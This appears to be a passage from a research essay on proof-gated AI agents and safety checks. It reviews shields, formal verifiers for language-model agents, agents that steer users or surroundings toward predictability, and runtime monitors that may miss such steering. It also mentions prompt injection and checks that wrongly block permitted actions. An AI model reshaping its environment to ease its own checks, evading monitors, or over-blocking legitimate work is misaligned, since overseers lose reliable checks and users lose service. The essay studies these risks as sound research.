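Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, obtain similar results with a simpler design. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes they could fall as low as a large negative number, −L. After consistently receiving good rewards, it therefore has little to gain from trying something new and much to lose. A mentor takes over whenever the agent expects a value of −1 or less, and also at random times that become rarer. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the share of steps on which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor shrinks over time, and they give a rate,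 which the earlier work lacked. The design is still idealized because it builds on AIXI, which no computer can run exactly.

In these designs, the mentor serves much the same purpose as the default in a proof-gated agent. For example, asking a gardener for help is a better default than doing nothing, but it requires paying the gardener. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) studies an agent that acts for itself in familiar situations and asks for help in others, aiming to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as its mentor does. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Plaut (2025) removes the mentor and lets the agent decline to act when a situation looks unfamiliar. This can work if some situations are close enough to what the agent already knows, but Plaut proves that if every situation is far from anything familiar, the agent has no safe way to find out which actions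 would help.

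## Whether agents steer toward surroundings they can predict

The inequalities in the 2014 work suggest that a proof-gated agent might sometimes remove things that make its surroundings hard to reason about. Researchers have seen related behaviour in other kinds of agent, which learned to catch moving objects, keep their distance from other cars, or change the people whose behaviour they were predicting. In most of these cases, training rewarded predictability, directly or indirectly. A proof requirement blocks actions but doesn't reward any, so these results are indirect evidence about its effects.

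### Cruise control when the model fails

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) presents *justified speculative control*, the working method most similar to a proof-gated agent. It is designed for agents that learn by trial and error. The designers start with a mathematical model of, say, a car and the road, and a computer-checked proof that certain control actions keep the car safe in that model. As it drives, the car runs two quick tests derived from this proof rather than searching for new proofs. A *controller monitor* checks whether the proof covers a given action, and a *model monitor* checks whether the latest events fit the model's equations.

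Each step runs as follows.

1. The learner compares the previous state, its last action and the current state with the model.
2. If they fit, it chooses among the actions that pass the controller monitor.
3. If they don't fit, it may choose any action.
4. It observes the result and updates its estimates.

Fulton and Platzer prove that the learner stays safe as long as the model is accurate. A proof-gated agent falls back on its default when it has no proof. This learner instead loses its restrictions in step 3, on the ground that a proof about the wrong model is a poor reason to forbid anything.

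In a variant of the method, Fulton and Platzer reward the learner for reducing its distance from states that the model covers. During step 3, the learner therefore gives up efficiency to try to get back to those states. They compared this variant with the original in a simulated cruise control, where one car follows another and random disturbances shift the distance between them. The table gives the number of starting states from which the car crashed.

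| Chance of a disturbance | No reward for returning | Reward for returning |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 2 |
| 25% | 18 | 16 |
| 50% | 41 | 34 |

The reward seems to help when disturbances are common. But the results are single counts, and they don't show how often the car returned to modelled states. Even if it always did, the reward would explain that, since it applies only when the verified restrictions are off.

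Another of their tests compares the same learning method with and without the verified restrictions, in a world that the model describes accurately. After 100,000 training steps, the unrestricted learner crashed from 10,492 of 12,848 starting states, fell so far behind that it lost the other car from 2,284, and followed steadily from 72. The restricted learner never crashed, but it lost the other car from 12,375 states and followed steadily from only 473. (Fulton and Platzer write that the restrictions led to fewer states of falling behind, but their table shows more than five times as many.)

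The learner may have lost the other car because the restrictions ruled out crashes before it had worked out how to follow at a steady distance. This is more likely than a retreat to an empty road, where there is less to predict. The other car already behaved exactly as the model described, so losing it made nothing more predictable.

Lifting restrictions when the model fails could even create the opposite incentive. If unverified actions earned more reward, a learner would have a reason to cause events its model didn't predict. The disturbances in this test were random, so the learner couldn't cause them.

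In the follow-up work, the agent reduces uncertainty by learning about the world rather than by avoiding what it can't predict. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) starts with several models, each with its own safety proof. Some are generated by altering an existing model and its proof together, for example to allow for a disturbance that the original left out. The learner takes only actions that are safe under every remaining model. When observations contradict a model, the learner discards it and then has more actions to choose from. An active version therefore favours safe actions whose results will rule out a model.

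In a cruise-control test where an unknown factor altered the car's acceleration, the new method had 204 fewer crashes than justified speculative control over 1,000 training episodes and earned more reward. It had no safety violations, as the paper's theorem guarantees when one of the starting models is accurate.

A proof-gated agent could likewise bring more actions within its proof budget by learning about its surroundings instead of simplifying them. For example, the gardening agent could release a dozen ladybirds and count how many stay. But Fulton and Platzer built the preference for informative actions into their learner, so their result doesn't show that an agent would choose experiments over paving unless it was designed to.

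### Rewarding familiar surroundings

Berseth, Geng and colleagues made a preference for orderly surroundings the agent's only goal. Their method, described in *SMiRL* (2019), keeps a running estimate, p, of how likely the agent is to encounter each state, based on the states it has visited so far in the current episode. The reward for reaching state s is

r(s) = log p(s)

The agent receives more reward in familiar states than in unusual ones. In one illustration, a robot stands outside in changeable weather. Building a shelter is unfamiliar at first, but conditions inside are much steadier, so the robot receives more reward in the long run.

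The agents learned several useful skills this way. One played Tetris almost perfectly without any reward from the game, because a board left alone keeps filling up in new patterns. A simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff. Agents in two scenarios based on the video game Doom learned to avoid fireballs. Berseth and colleagues also mention agents shooting enemies, which would remove a source of surprise, but in those scenarios they mainly measure the damage the agent takes.

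In another game, enemies chase the agent through a haunted house that has one safe room. The doors move between episodes, so looking for the room brings more surprise at first but less later. The agent learned to search for the doors and reach the room when it had an added bonus for exploration, but without the bonus it didn't explore enough to find the room.

*Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest example of an agent removing sources of uncertainty. The agent moves around a grid and can catch butterflies that fly at random. An agent rewarded for minimizing surprise learned to catch the butterflies, which reduced the number of possible arrangements of the grid. An agent rewarded for maximizing surprise learned to avoid them. The contrast was clear on a 32 × 32 grid, where an agent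 moving at random caught few butterflies, but on a 10 × 10 grid even the random agent caught most of them.

Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, repeated the test on a 10 × 10 grid with 15 random seeds. The surprise minimizer caught an average of 2.71 butterflies per episode, and a random walker caught 2.29. But two agents rewarded for novelty caught more, 3.26 and 3.47. For the agent that caught 3.47, each catch led to a state that counted as new because the number of surviving butterflies had changed. An agent that removes moving objects therefore isn't necessarily seeking predictability. The comparison may also be unfair to the surprise minimizer, since Furutanpey and Dustdar trained their agents for 250,000 steps, while Hugessen and colleagues used 10 million.

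Surroundings can also be predictable without being familiar. A train that runs to a timetable may pass through unfamiliar places all day, but its position an hour from now is easy to predict. *SMiRL* would penalise the unfamiliar places. *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization* (2023) instead penalises uncertainty about the agent's path. This is closer to what a prover needs, because a proof about the train can rely on the timetable even if nobody has made the journey before.

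People can also be a source of surprise. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) applies the method to a controller that influences how office workers use energy. Minimizing the controller's surprise means encouraging the workers to use similar amounts of energy from day to day. Steady use may be convenient for everyone, but the reward for stability is the same whether the routine helps the workers or only makes the controller's task easier.

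### The dark room

The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed that living things act to minimize surprise over the long run, and this theory inspired *SMiRL*. Critics of the theory raised the *dark room* objection, which is that an agent that wants only to avoid surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there.

Friston and colleagues replied that an organism's nature gives it expectations about the states it should be in. An animal that expects to be fed would find starving in a dark room very surprising. This reply works for animals, but as Furutanpey and Dustdar point out, an artificial agent rewarded only for low surprise has no such expectations. Berseth and colleagues deal with the problem differently. They intend their method for *unstable* worlds, where disruptive events happen even if the agent does nothing.

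The experiments support the objection in stable worlds. In a maze with no moving parts, Hugessen and colleagues' surprise minimizer stood still. In Furutanpey and Dustdar's version, the minimizer reached the exit in at most about 1% of episodes. Their own agent is rewarded for learning how the world works and penalized for random outcomes, with the penalty mattering more once there is little left to learn. It reached the exit in 79% of episodes at its peak, but this fell to 4% by the end of training as it ran out of things to learn about the maze.

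A proof-gated agent's utility function can keep it from retreating somewhere quiet and predictable, as an animal's expectations do. The gardening agent wouldn't sit in the shed all summer if it could prove that watering was better. But the utility function rules out only the predictable surroundings that score badly, and a paved garden with healthy plants in pots scores well.

### Keeping a safe distance

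Most agents have a task as well as any preference for predictability. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, studied this combination by limiting how much information an agent could take from its observations. The agent learns a model that predicts its own compressed description of the next state. If z is the current description, a the action and z′ the next description, its reward is

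r + λ[log m(z′ | z, a) − log φ(z′ | s′)]

Here r is the ordinary task reward, and λ is the weight of the penalty on information. m is the probability that the agent's model gave to the next description, and φ is the probability of that description once the agent has observed the new state, s′. In effect, the agent loses reward for new information that it did not predict correctly. It can reduce this penalty by improving its predictions or by going where prediction is easy.

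In a driving simulation, agents with tighter information limits overtook fewer cars. When they had to stay in their lane, they kept more than 30 metres behind the car in front. Agents used more information when another car was within 15 metres, so keeping back let them use less. They left the other cars alone and chose a quieter stretch of road. A proof-gated agent under similar pressure might also find it easier to avoid the visitors than to lock them out.

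The information limit made agents more robust to missing observations and to changes in the simulated physics. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that it often reduces reward on the original task, and think this is probably unavoidable.

### Predictors that change what they predict

Predictive systems can change their surroundings without controlling a car or a robot. A news service that predicts what its users will click can improve its accuracy by learning their tastes, but also by making their tastes more uniform or driving away users who are hard to predict. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) asked when a learning system would improve its performance by changing its surroundings in this way.

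In Krueger and colleagues' simplest test, a program predicts two random numbers with an average of 0, so the best guess for each is 0. But if its guess for one number is above 0.5, the other stops varying at the next step. Guessing above 0.5 therefore increases the present error but makes the next round easier. Programs trained in the ordinary way, to reduce their present error, almost never did this. Many did once the researchers added *population-based training*, which trains many copies at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Each program still learned only from its present errors, but the copying favoured programs that had made their own later rounds easier.

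Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news service in which reading an article increases a user's interest in similar ones, and users who dislike the recommendations tend to leave. Over 20 runs, population-based training produced more accurate recommendations sooner than ordinary training, and also changed users' interests faster and by more. At the same accuracy, it changed interests more than ordinary training only when accuracy was above 60%, and less when accuracy was low. The researchers built these effects on users into the simulation, so the result is evidence about which training methods exploit them, not about how much real news services change their readers.

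They also tried moving the programs between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own changes. This greatly reduced the behaviour in the simple tests but didn't work well in the news simulation.

The selection result suggests how a proof requirement could create a similar pressure. The verifier only accepts or rejects proofs, but the suggester's builders might train the suggester by rewarding it for accepted proofs. Over many seasons, it could then learn to propose changes that make later proofs easier, even if nobody asked it to simplify the garden.

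In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) mathematically analyze predictions that affect their own outcomes. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They distinguish *performatively stable* predictors from *performatively optimal* ones. A stable predictor is the best one for the world that its own predictions produce, so retraining it on data from that world changes nothing. An optimal predictor has the lowest error after accounting for how each predictor would change the world.

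Their example of a biased coin shows the difference. Suppose the chance of heads is 70%, plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 75% is stable, because it makes the true chance exactly 75%. Its expected squared error is 0.1875. A forecast of 83.3% is too high, because it makes the true chance only 76.7%, but its expected squared error is lower, at 0.1833. The exaggerated forecast does better because it makes the coin less random. In general, if μ is the coin's original bias and ε is the strength of the forecast's influence (both 0.2 here), the stable forecast exceeds 50% by μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one by μ/(1 − 2ε).

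Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's later review of the field, *Performative Prediction* (2023), describes two mechanisms, learning and steering. A predictor can learn patterns in the world as it is, or steer the world toward outcomes it can predict. Repeated retraining does not deliberately steer, because each new model treats the latest data as fixed. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of continuously learning algorithms converges to stability.

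Stability isn't necessarily good, though. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case where methods that look for stable points end up with the highest possible error. Predictions also don't always make the world more predictable. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that a prediction can make itself wrong, as when drivers avoid a road because of a forecast traffic jam.

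Accurate predictions are therefore weak evidence that a predictor has not influenced the outcomes. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can actively shape outcomes and still make predictions that no efficient test can tell apart from the true outcomes. This matters for the proposal to check a safeguarded system's observations against its world model as it runs. The check could catch a model that is wrong about a living garden, but it might not catch a system that has paved the garden to make it easier to predict.

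### Testing the gate itself

None of these experiments compares the same planner with and without a proof check in a world where it can remove sources of uncertainty. The butterfly grid would be a good starting point, but catching butterflies is also the task there, so a better test would use a world where removing moving objects has no value of its own.

Suppose a robot has 100 steps to water a small walled garden while visitors wander through it. Its utility is the share of beds that are wet at the end. Doing nothing, the default, is worth 0.50 because rain will reach half the beds. Watering around the visitors is worth 0.80. Ushering everyone out and locking the gate before watering is worth 0.75 because it takes extra time. A planner that estimates these values correctly and faces no proof check will water around the visitors.

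Researchers could then run four versions with the same candidate plans, value estimates and random seeds:

- **No check.** The robot carries out the plan with the highest estimated value.
- **Proof check.** It carries out the best plan for which it has a short enough proof that the plan is at least as good as the default.
- **Exact check.** A computer calculates each plan's true expected utility, which is feasible in a small grid, and allows every plan that is at least as good as the default.
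- **Random check.** A filter rejects plans at random, as often as the proof check does.

With the exact check, the robot could water around the visitors, so it should leave the gate open. If the robot locked visitors out more often with the proof check than with either the exact or the random check, the difference would come from which plans have short proofs.

If the proof requirement creates pressure to simplify, the robot should also lock the gate more often as visitors are added, and less often as the proof budget grows. If each visitor can stand still or move in one of four directions, two visitors have 25 possible joint moves in one step and 625 possible sequences in two steps. A clever proof might not have to list them all, but proofs about a crowded garden should generally be longer.

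The agent might also choose more often to do nothing, which would support the view that proof requirements make agents passive. Ushering people out could require as long a proof as working around them, since both proofs depend on where the people go. The researchers should therefore include an option that needs a shorter proof, such as locking the gate before anyone arrives.

A fifth version could train the planner by rewarding it for every proof that passes. If this were the only version that learned to lock the gate early, the pressure to do so would come from training on the verifier's decisions, and builders could avoid it by training the planner another way.

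The researchers would need to repeat the experiment with several sets of axioms. An axiom that visitors always keep to the paths would make it easy to prove that watering around them is safe, while a detailed model of how each visitor walks might make the proof too long. The robot could then lock the gate under one set of axioms and leave it open under another, even though the visitors behaved identically.

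## How much performance proof and safety checks have cost in practice

Engineers already use formal checks to restrict learned controllers, cars and language-model agents, and some have measured how the checks affect performance. The results are mixed: some robots stop moving in a crowd because they can't rule out a collision, but some learning agents do better with a check than without one. This evidence only partly fits the dilemma that sceptics expect, in which a filter that people can prove safe would forbid so much that the system became useless, and a looser one would let through actions that nobody had proved safe.

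Unlike a proof-gated agent, which must prove that an action is at least as good as a default, most of these systems need to show only that an action is safe or permitted. Their designers also tend to do the proving in advance by building a filter that provably enforces a rule, and the system then runs each action through it. An action therefore usually fails because it could do harm according to the model or the rules, and rarely because its proof is too long. The performance losses are better evidence about target theorems, world models and defaults than about proof budgets.

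### Safety shields

A *safety shield* blocks or replaces any action by a learned controller that fails a formally checked safety condition. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea to agents that learn by trial and error.

The designers supply a safety rule and a rough model of what could happen after each action. A computer treats this as a game in which the environment may make any move the model allows, and finds every state from which the agent can obey the rule forever, whatever the environment does. The shield permits an action only if every possible result is one of those states. It can either give the agent a list of safe actions or let the agent choose and replace any unsafe choice.

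One of their examples, a hot water tank, shows how planning for the worst case shrinks the set of allowed actions. The tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. When the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second, and between 0 and 1 flow out. The valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. In the worst case, opening it adds 3 × 2 = 6 litres before it can close again, so the shield blocks opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres. A designer who planned for mid-range flows of 1.5 litres in and 0.5 out per second would expect a gain of 3 litres and could set the limit at 96.

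The difference grows with the time the shield has to cover. If the valve had to stay open for 30 seconds, up to 60 litres could flow in, and the limit would fall to 39 litres, compared with 69 litres at moderate flows.

With the three-second rule, the shield did not measurably reduce performance. Agents with and without it both learned to run the tank as efficiently as possible, and the shielded ones learned much sooner. Alshiekh and colleagues also tested shields in two small grid worlds, a driving simulation and the video game Seaquest. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In Seaquest, the shield enforced rules about when a submarine must surface, and the score stayed about the same.

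Shields probably help learning because the agent doesn't waste time on mistakes that the designers already know about. The tests also favour shields somewhat. The agent loses reward when it crashes, so preventing crashes raises its score, and in the grid worlds the shield had an exact model of the environment. With an accurate model, Fulton and Platzer's verified cruise control also avoided every crash, but it usually lost the car it was following.

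The method for replacing unsafe actions also affected performance. In one grid world, where another robot circled the centre, only one version of the agent found the best route. It ranked three actions, the shield took the highest-ranked safe one, and the agent received no penalty for its unsafe suggestions. Shielded agents that offered only one action, or received penalties, learned a worse route under the same safety rule.

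### Allowing a little risk

A worst-case shield ignores how likely an accident is. Newer shields often use probabilities instead. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of taking action a in state s as

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, and V(s′) is the probability of an accident from there if the agent behaves as safely as possible. The shield allows actions whose risk is at most a threshold δ. If every action is riskier, it allows only the least risky ones.

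Suppose a robot is crossing ice beside lava, and each step has a 10% chance of sliding it one tile toward the lava. Counting only the next two steps, a step taken right beside the lava has a risk of at least 10%. A step taken one tile further away has a risk of 1%, because the robot would have to slide twice in a row. A risk threshold of 1% would allow that step, but a threshold of 0.1% would forbid it. A worst-case shield would forbid every row from which repeated slides could reach the lava, which might be all of the ice.

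Pranger and Könighofer ran a similar test with thresholds of 1% and 0.1%. Both shields led to high reward early in training, with only a few falls into the lava. An unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in. In another test, an opponent patrolled the grid, and the shield allowed no risk, even if the opponent made the worst possible moves. The shielded agent soon learned to reach its goal, whereas the unshielded agent never learned to avoid getting caught.

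Ruling out every accident therefore doesn't have to reduce performance much. The loss was small here because the grid still had a safe route to the goal. But these worlds are small, and the software can only handle small problems because it has to list every state of the model.

Shields with the same safety target can also differ in how much they forbid. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) compares several in environments where each action has known probabilities of leading to each next state. Shields that evaluated an action using only the current state were often considerably stricter than shields that also used the agent's history. Using history takes more computation, because the shield must solve an optimization problem to decide whether to allow a choice. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) similarly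 compares two shields for several agents that share a space but each see only part of it. The better one prevented all collisions while the agents still reached their targets at a high rate.

### The robot that stops in a crowd

A rule against collisions can greatly reduce a robot's performance when many people are around. In 2010, Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described the *freezing robot problem*, in which a robot in a dense crowd stops because its planner classifies every path as unsafe. The robot uses an ordinary planner and doesn't check formal proofs, but it follows the same logic as a strict shield by moving only when it finds a path it classifies as collision-free.

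A person walking at 1.4 metres per second could be anywhere within 1.4 metres after one second, a circle of about 6 square metres, which grows to about 25 square metres after two seconds. In a crowd with one person per square metre, about six people could reach any given spot within a second, and about 25 could reach it within two. If the robot must avoid every place where somebody might be, it finds no path.

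Better prediction alone isn't enough to keep a robot from freezing. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) notes that a robot can freeze even if it knows exactly where everyone else will walk, as long as it doesn't expect them to cooperate. For example, if two people walk side by side toward a robot in a narrow corridor, and the robot assumes that they will keep to their present paths, it sees no gap and has to back away. But each of them would probably move over a little as the robot approached.

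The fix is to predict the movements of the robot and the people together, so that a path can count as safe because others will make room for it. The more accurate model lets the robot move more freely without allowing more collisions. But the robot's safety now depends on people's cooperation. Someone looking at a phone may not move over, and a valid proof that assumes everyone does would not rule out a collision.

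*Frozone* (2020) tries to keep a robot from freezing without relying on pedestrians to cooperate. The robot tracks nearby pedestrians, identifies which ones could cause it to freeze, and steers around the area where that would happen. This is a harmless, intended example of an agent choosing easier surroundings. The method is meant for crowds of up to about one person per square metre. In denser crowds, a robot can hardly avoid freezing completely unless people cooperate.

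### Cars that must not cause a crash

A self-driving car would also freeze if it had to rule out every collision, because a driver in the next lane could swerve into it at any moment. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), which the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, requires only that the car keep to distances and responses that prevent it from *causing* a crash, under stated assumptions about how others behave.

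The best-known rule sets the minimum gap between a car and the one in front:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² ÷ (2·b_min) − v_f² ÷ (2·b_max)

If the result is negative, the required gap is zero. Here v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f is the speed of the front car. The rear car takes a time ρ to respond, and might accelerate at up to a meanwhile. It then brakes at a rate of at least b_min, while the front car brakes at no more than b_max. The first three terms give the distance the rear car may need to stop, and the last is the shortest distance in which the front car can stop. If the gap becomes too small, the rear car must make a *proper response*, which here means braking. This response is the default.

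The required gap depends heavily on how hard the front car might brake. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s² and b_min = 5 m/s². The last column of the table shows how many 5-metre cars, at most, could use one lane per hour at this speed and spacing.

| Assumption about the front car | Required gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| It could stop instantly | 111 m | 930 |
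| It brakes at up to 8 m/s² | 55 m | 1,800 |
| It brakes at up to 6 m/s² | 36 m | 2,600 |

Assuming that the front car cannot stop instantly nearly doubles the lane's capacity. Assuming gentler braking raises capacity by almost another 50%, but the proof then no longer covers a front car that brakes at 8 m/s². These figures come from the formula, and real traffic also depends on lane changes, junctions and drivers who move into the gap.

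*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of RSS, acknowledges that the rules can sacrifice progress, comfort and fuel efficiency, and discusses ways to make them more permissive. For example, if the car may swerve as well as brake in an emergency, it needs to meet only a much weaker safety condition. A rule could also take account of whether another car is signalling, or vary between a motorway and a town. These changes let the car do more by using more information or better responses, so they don't necessarily make it less safe.

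RSS avoids paralysis by assigning responsibility. A car that keeps its distance from the vehicle in front doesn't have to prove that nobody will hit it from behind, because the driver behind is responsible for avoiding that collision. Near a pedestrian, the car must be able to stop at least half a metre away, but the rules allow for cases where someone jumps out from behind an obstacle and the car can't stop in time.

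This is a reasonable standard for driving, since no car could meet a stricter one and still drive, but meeting it proves less than most people mean by "safe". Pedestrians don't always behave as the model assumes, and a slippery road may prevent the car from braking at b_min. Assigning blame also doesn't reduce a pedestrian's injuries. The designers made the proof possible partly by leaving some accidents out of the theorem.

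### Language-model agents with formal rules

Language-model agents often act by calling software tools, such as one that cancels an airline booking. Each call has a name and definite inputs, so formal rules are easier to write for a booking agent than for a robot in a crowd. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) finds that theorem proving gives the strongest assurance but so far works only for agents that act through code.

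Designers can prove safety properties of the rules that actions must follow, rather than of every action. *Tether* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that one set of rules preserves seven safety properties, however many permitted actions the agent takes. The system can then check each new action against the rules.

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to turn a written security request into a small program that allows or blocks actions. A verifier must prove that the program meets formal conditions, which the language model also writes. While the agent works, a language model extracts the facts the program needs, such as the recipients of an email. The proof covers only the program, so the extracted facts could still be wrong.

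The researchers tested VeriGuard on agents under attack, for example through malicious instructions hidden in data the agent reads. They also compared five fallback rules, using the model Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| What happens when the program refuses an action | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole task ends | 0% | 0% |
| The system blocks the action, and the agent continues | 0% | 38.1% |
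| The system blocks only the offending tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| The agent receives a warning and makes a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| The agent receives a warning, and the system also blocks the tool call | 0% | 63.3% |

With the same model and the same approach to checking, the share of tasks completed ranged from zero to almost two-thirds. Four of the five rules stopped every attack, so differences in protection don't explain most of this variation. An agent that knows why an action was refused can often find another way to complete the task.

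Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 42.1% of its tasks under attack with no defence, so the best fallback rule raised its performance considerably. VeriGuard also raised the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 56.7% to 67.3%) and GPT-4.1 (from 43.1% to 57.1%), but slightly lowered that of Claude Sonnet 4 (from 89.0% to 85.1%). Claude Sonnet 4 completed 99.8% of its tasks without an attack or a check. The drop from 99.8% to 85.1% doesn't isolate the check's effect, because even a failed attack can disrupt a task.

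It's also unclear how much the proof contributed. When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's components one at a time, successful attacks fell to zero before they added formal verification. Using a language model to simply judge each action also stopped every attack, though agents completed fewer tasks under this method (40.2% with Gemini 2.5 Flash). The formal proof may still protect against attacks that the test didn't include.

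### Recovering from a refusal

Smaller models are often bad at finding another approach when a check blocks their first one. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two models, with 9 and 20 billion parameters, on simulated airline and retail customer service. The verifier was a language model and did not require a formal proof, but agents still had to find another approach after a refusal. In one setting the verifier caught 94% of forbidden proposals. Yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without breaking a rule, and after a refusal they usually repeated themselves or stalled.

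Overall task success hardly changed. With the verifier that had the written rules, for example, the larger model's success rate went from 22.7% to 23.3% on airline tasks and from 21.2% to 21.5% on retail tasks. The main drawback was extra computation, since planning and checking together used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes). After three refusals in a row, the system carried out the agent's latest proposal anyway, whereas a proof-gated agent would by default not carry it out. This happened in fewer than 1.5% of the runs with a verifier.

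*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a way to recover by checking its whole plan before the agent starts. The plan is a flowchart of tool calls and conditions. An automated verifier tries to prove that every call has valid inputs, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every route through it obeys the rules. If the proof fails, a language model revises the plan, up to eight times. The agent then uses the plan as a guide, and a monitor blocks any call that would break a rule. If no plan passes in full, the agent uses the best partly verified one, so the system isn't strictly proof-gated.

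This table shows the share of tasks that two of the four tested models completed. Toolathlon is a set of long tasks, and the tests used a selection involving files, documents and a command line.

| Model and tasks | Completed without a check | Completed without a check or a violation | Completed with Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, retail | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
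| Claude Opus 4.6, Toolathlon | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, airline | 48.0% | 34.0% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, retail | 27.2% | 20.2% | 35.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Toolathlon | 11.6% | 2.3% | 11.6% |

With Soteria, no agent broke any of the formal rules, as expected, because the monitor enforces the same rules that the researchers used to count violations. The rise in completed tasks is more impressive. On Toolathlon, however, Claude Opus 4.6 completed fewer tasks than it did without a check, and Claude Haiku 4.5's completion rate fell from 16.3% to 9.3%. Whether these drops are a real loss depends on whether a task counts as a success when the agent breaks a rule while completing it.

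Some of those rules concern what the agent does later. For example, after writing a file, the agent must read it back to make sure it is correct. A check on individual actions can't guarantee that the agent will do this, but a proof about the whole plan can.

The proof alone barely improved performance. GPT-5.4-mini completed 44% of the airline tasks without a violation with an unverified plan and 46% with a verified one. Gemini 3 Flash completed 32% either way. Reusable sub-plans raised these scores to 50% and 38%, and the monitor raised them to 60% and 62%.

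The sub-plans are standard procedures, such as cancelling a booking, that the verifier has already checked. Using them reduced the typical plan from 11 states to 8, and the share of plans that passed in full rose from 38 of 60 to 65 of 68. The simpler plans were easier to prove, but the agent could still carry out the same procedures because each new proof relied on the old ones. A designer can therefore weaken a bias toward simple actions by building a library of proved sub-plans.

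Soteria raised the average cost of running Claude Opus 4.6 on airline tasks from $0.32 to $0.80 per task, because it made a new plan at every turn of the conversation. On Toolathlon it needed only one plan, which prevented so many wasted steps that the cost fell from $0.97 to $0.43.

### When the rules or the model are wrong

A simple check can work well if its rule is accurate. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, wrote four short programs that check an airline agent's proposed changes against the company's policy and the current booking before the booking system makes them. The programs do this without proving theorems, and the agent receives a reason for any refusal. The small model GPT-4o-mini completed 42.0% of tasks with these checks and 29.6% without them. At least one check intervened in 83 of 250 runs, and most of the improvement came on tasks where a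 check intervened.

The improvement came almost entirely from one check, which correctly blocked 161 cancellations that the policy didn't allow and made no wrong blocks. But about 95% of the actions that another check blocked were permissible. Both checks were deterministic, which made their answers consistent but not necessarily correct. The checks also added little in a retail test, where the tools already blocked most forbidden changes.

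The newer model GPT-5.2 needed less correction. The checks intervened in 43 of 250 runs, and the model's success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. Reddy and colleagues treat this result as suggestive because they didn't repeat the test.

Formal rules need the same scrutiny. He and colleagues spent a few hours writing and checking the rules for each set of tasks, and still had to correct some and add others after examining the results. In one of VeriGuard's tests, which used web tasks that some users are not allowed to perform, between 5% and 9% of the refusals were mistaken.

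*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) deals with unreliable rules by giving each rule a weight. The system extracts rules from policy documents, uses formal checks to see which ones an action breaks, and combines the results into a verdict. It wrongly flagged 4.8% of safe behaviour and identified 90.1% of the rules that agents broke. The weights reduce false alarms, but they also allow an action that breaks a rule to pass.

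When Chen and colleagues used the system to guide a web agent, the share of its successful tasks that followed the rules rose from 22.8% to 50.7% on the software site GitLab, and from 46.8% to 65.3% on a shopping site. These figures exclude failed tasks, so they don't show how many tasks failed because of the check. Suppose an agent completes 60 tasks, 30 of them within the rules. If a check stops the other 30 and also makes 20 of the compliant ones fail, compliance among successful tasks rises from 50% to 100%, but the agent completes only 10 tasks.

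A shield can also learn its model while the agent works, so designers have less to get right in advance. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates the shield as new data come in, and finds a trade-off between safety and exploration. The agent may need to try forbidden actions to collect data about them. If a shield stopped the gardening agent from releasing any ladybirds because nobody knew whether they would stay, the agent would never find out.

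## What changes when the proposer becomes stronger

A better suggester changes what a proof-gated agent does, even if the verifier, the target theorem and the default action stay the same. Suppose the old suggester could find proofs of up to 1,000 lines, the new one can find proofs of up to 10,000, and the verifier can check them. Every action that passed before still passes, because a valid 200-line proof is still valid when the limit rises. The set of provable actions can therefore only grow, so the utility of the best provable action never falls.

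Impact follows no such rule. The best action in the larger set may change more of the world than the old one, or less.

### The garden with a better prover

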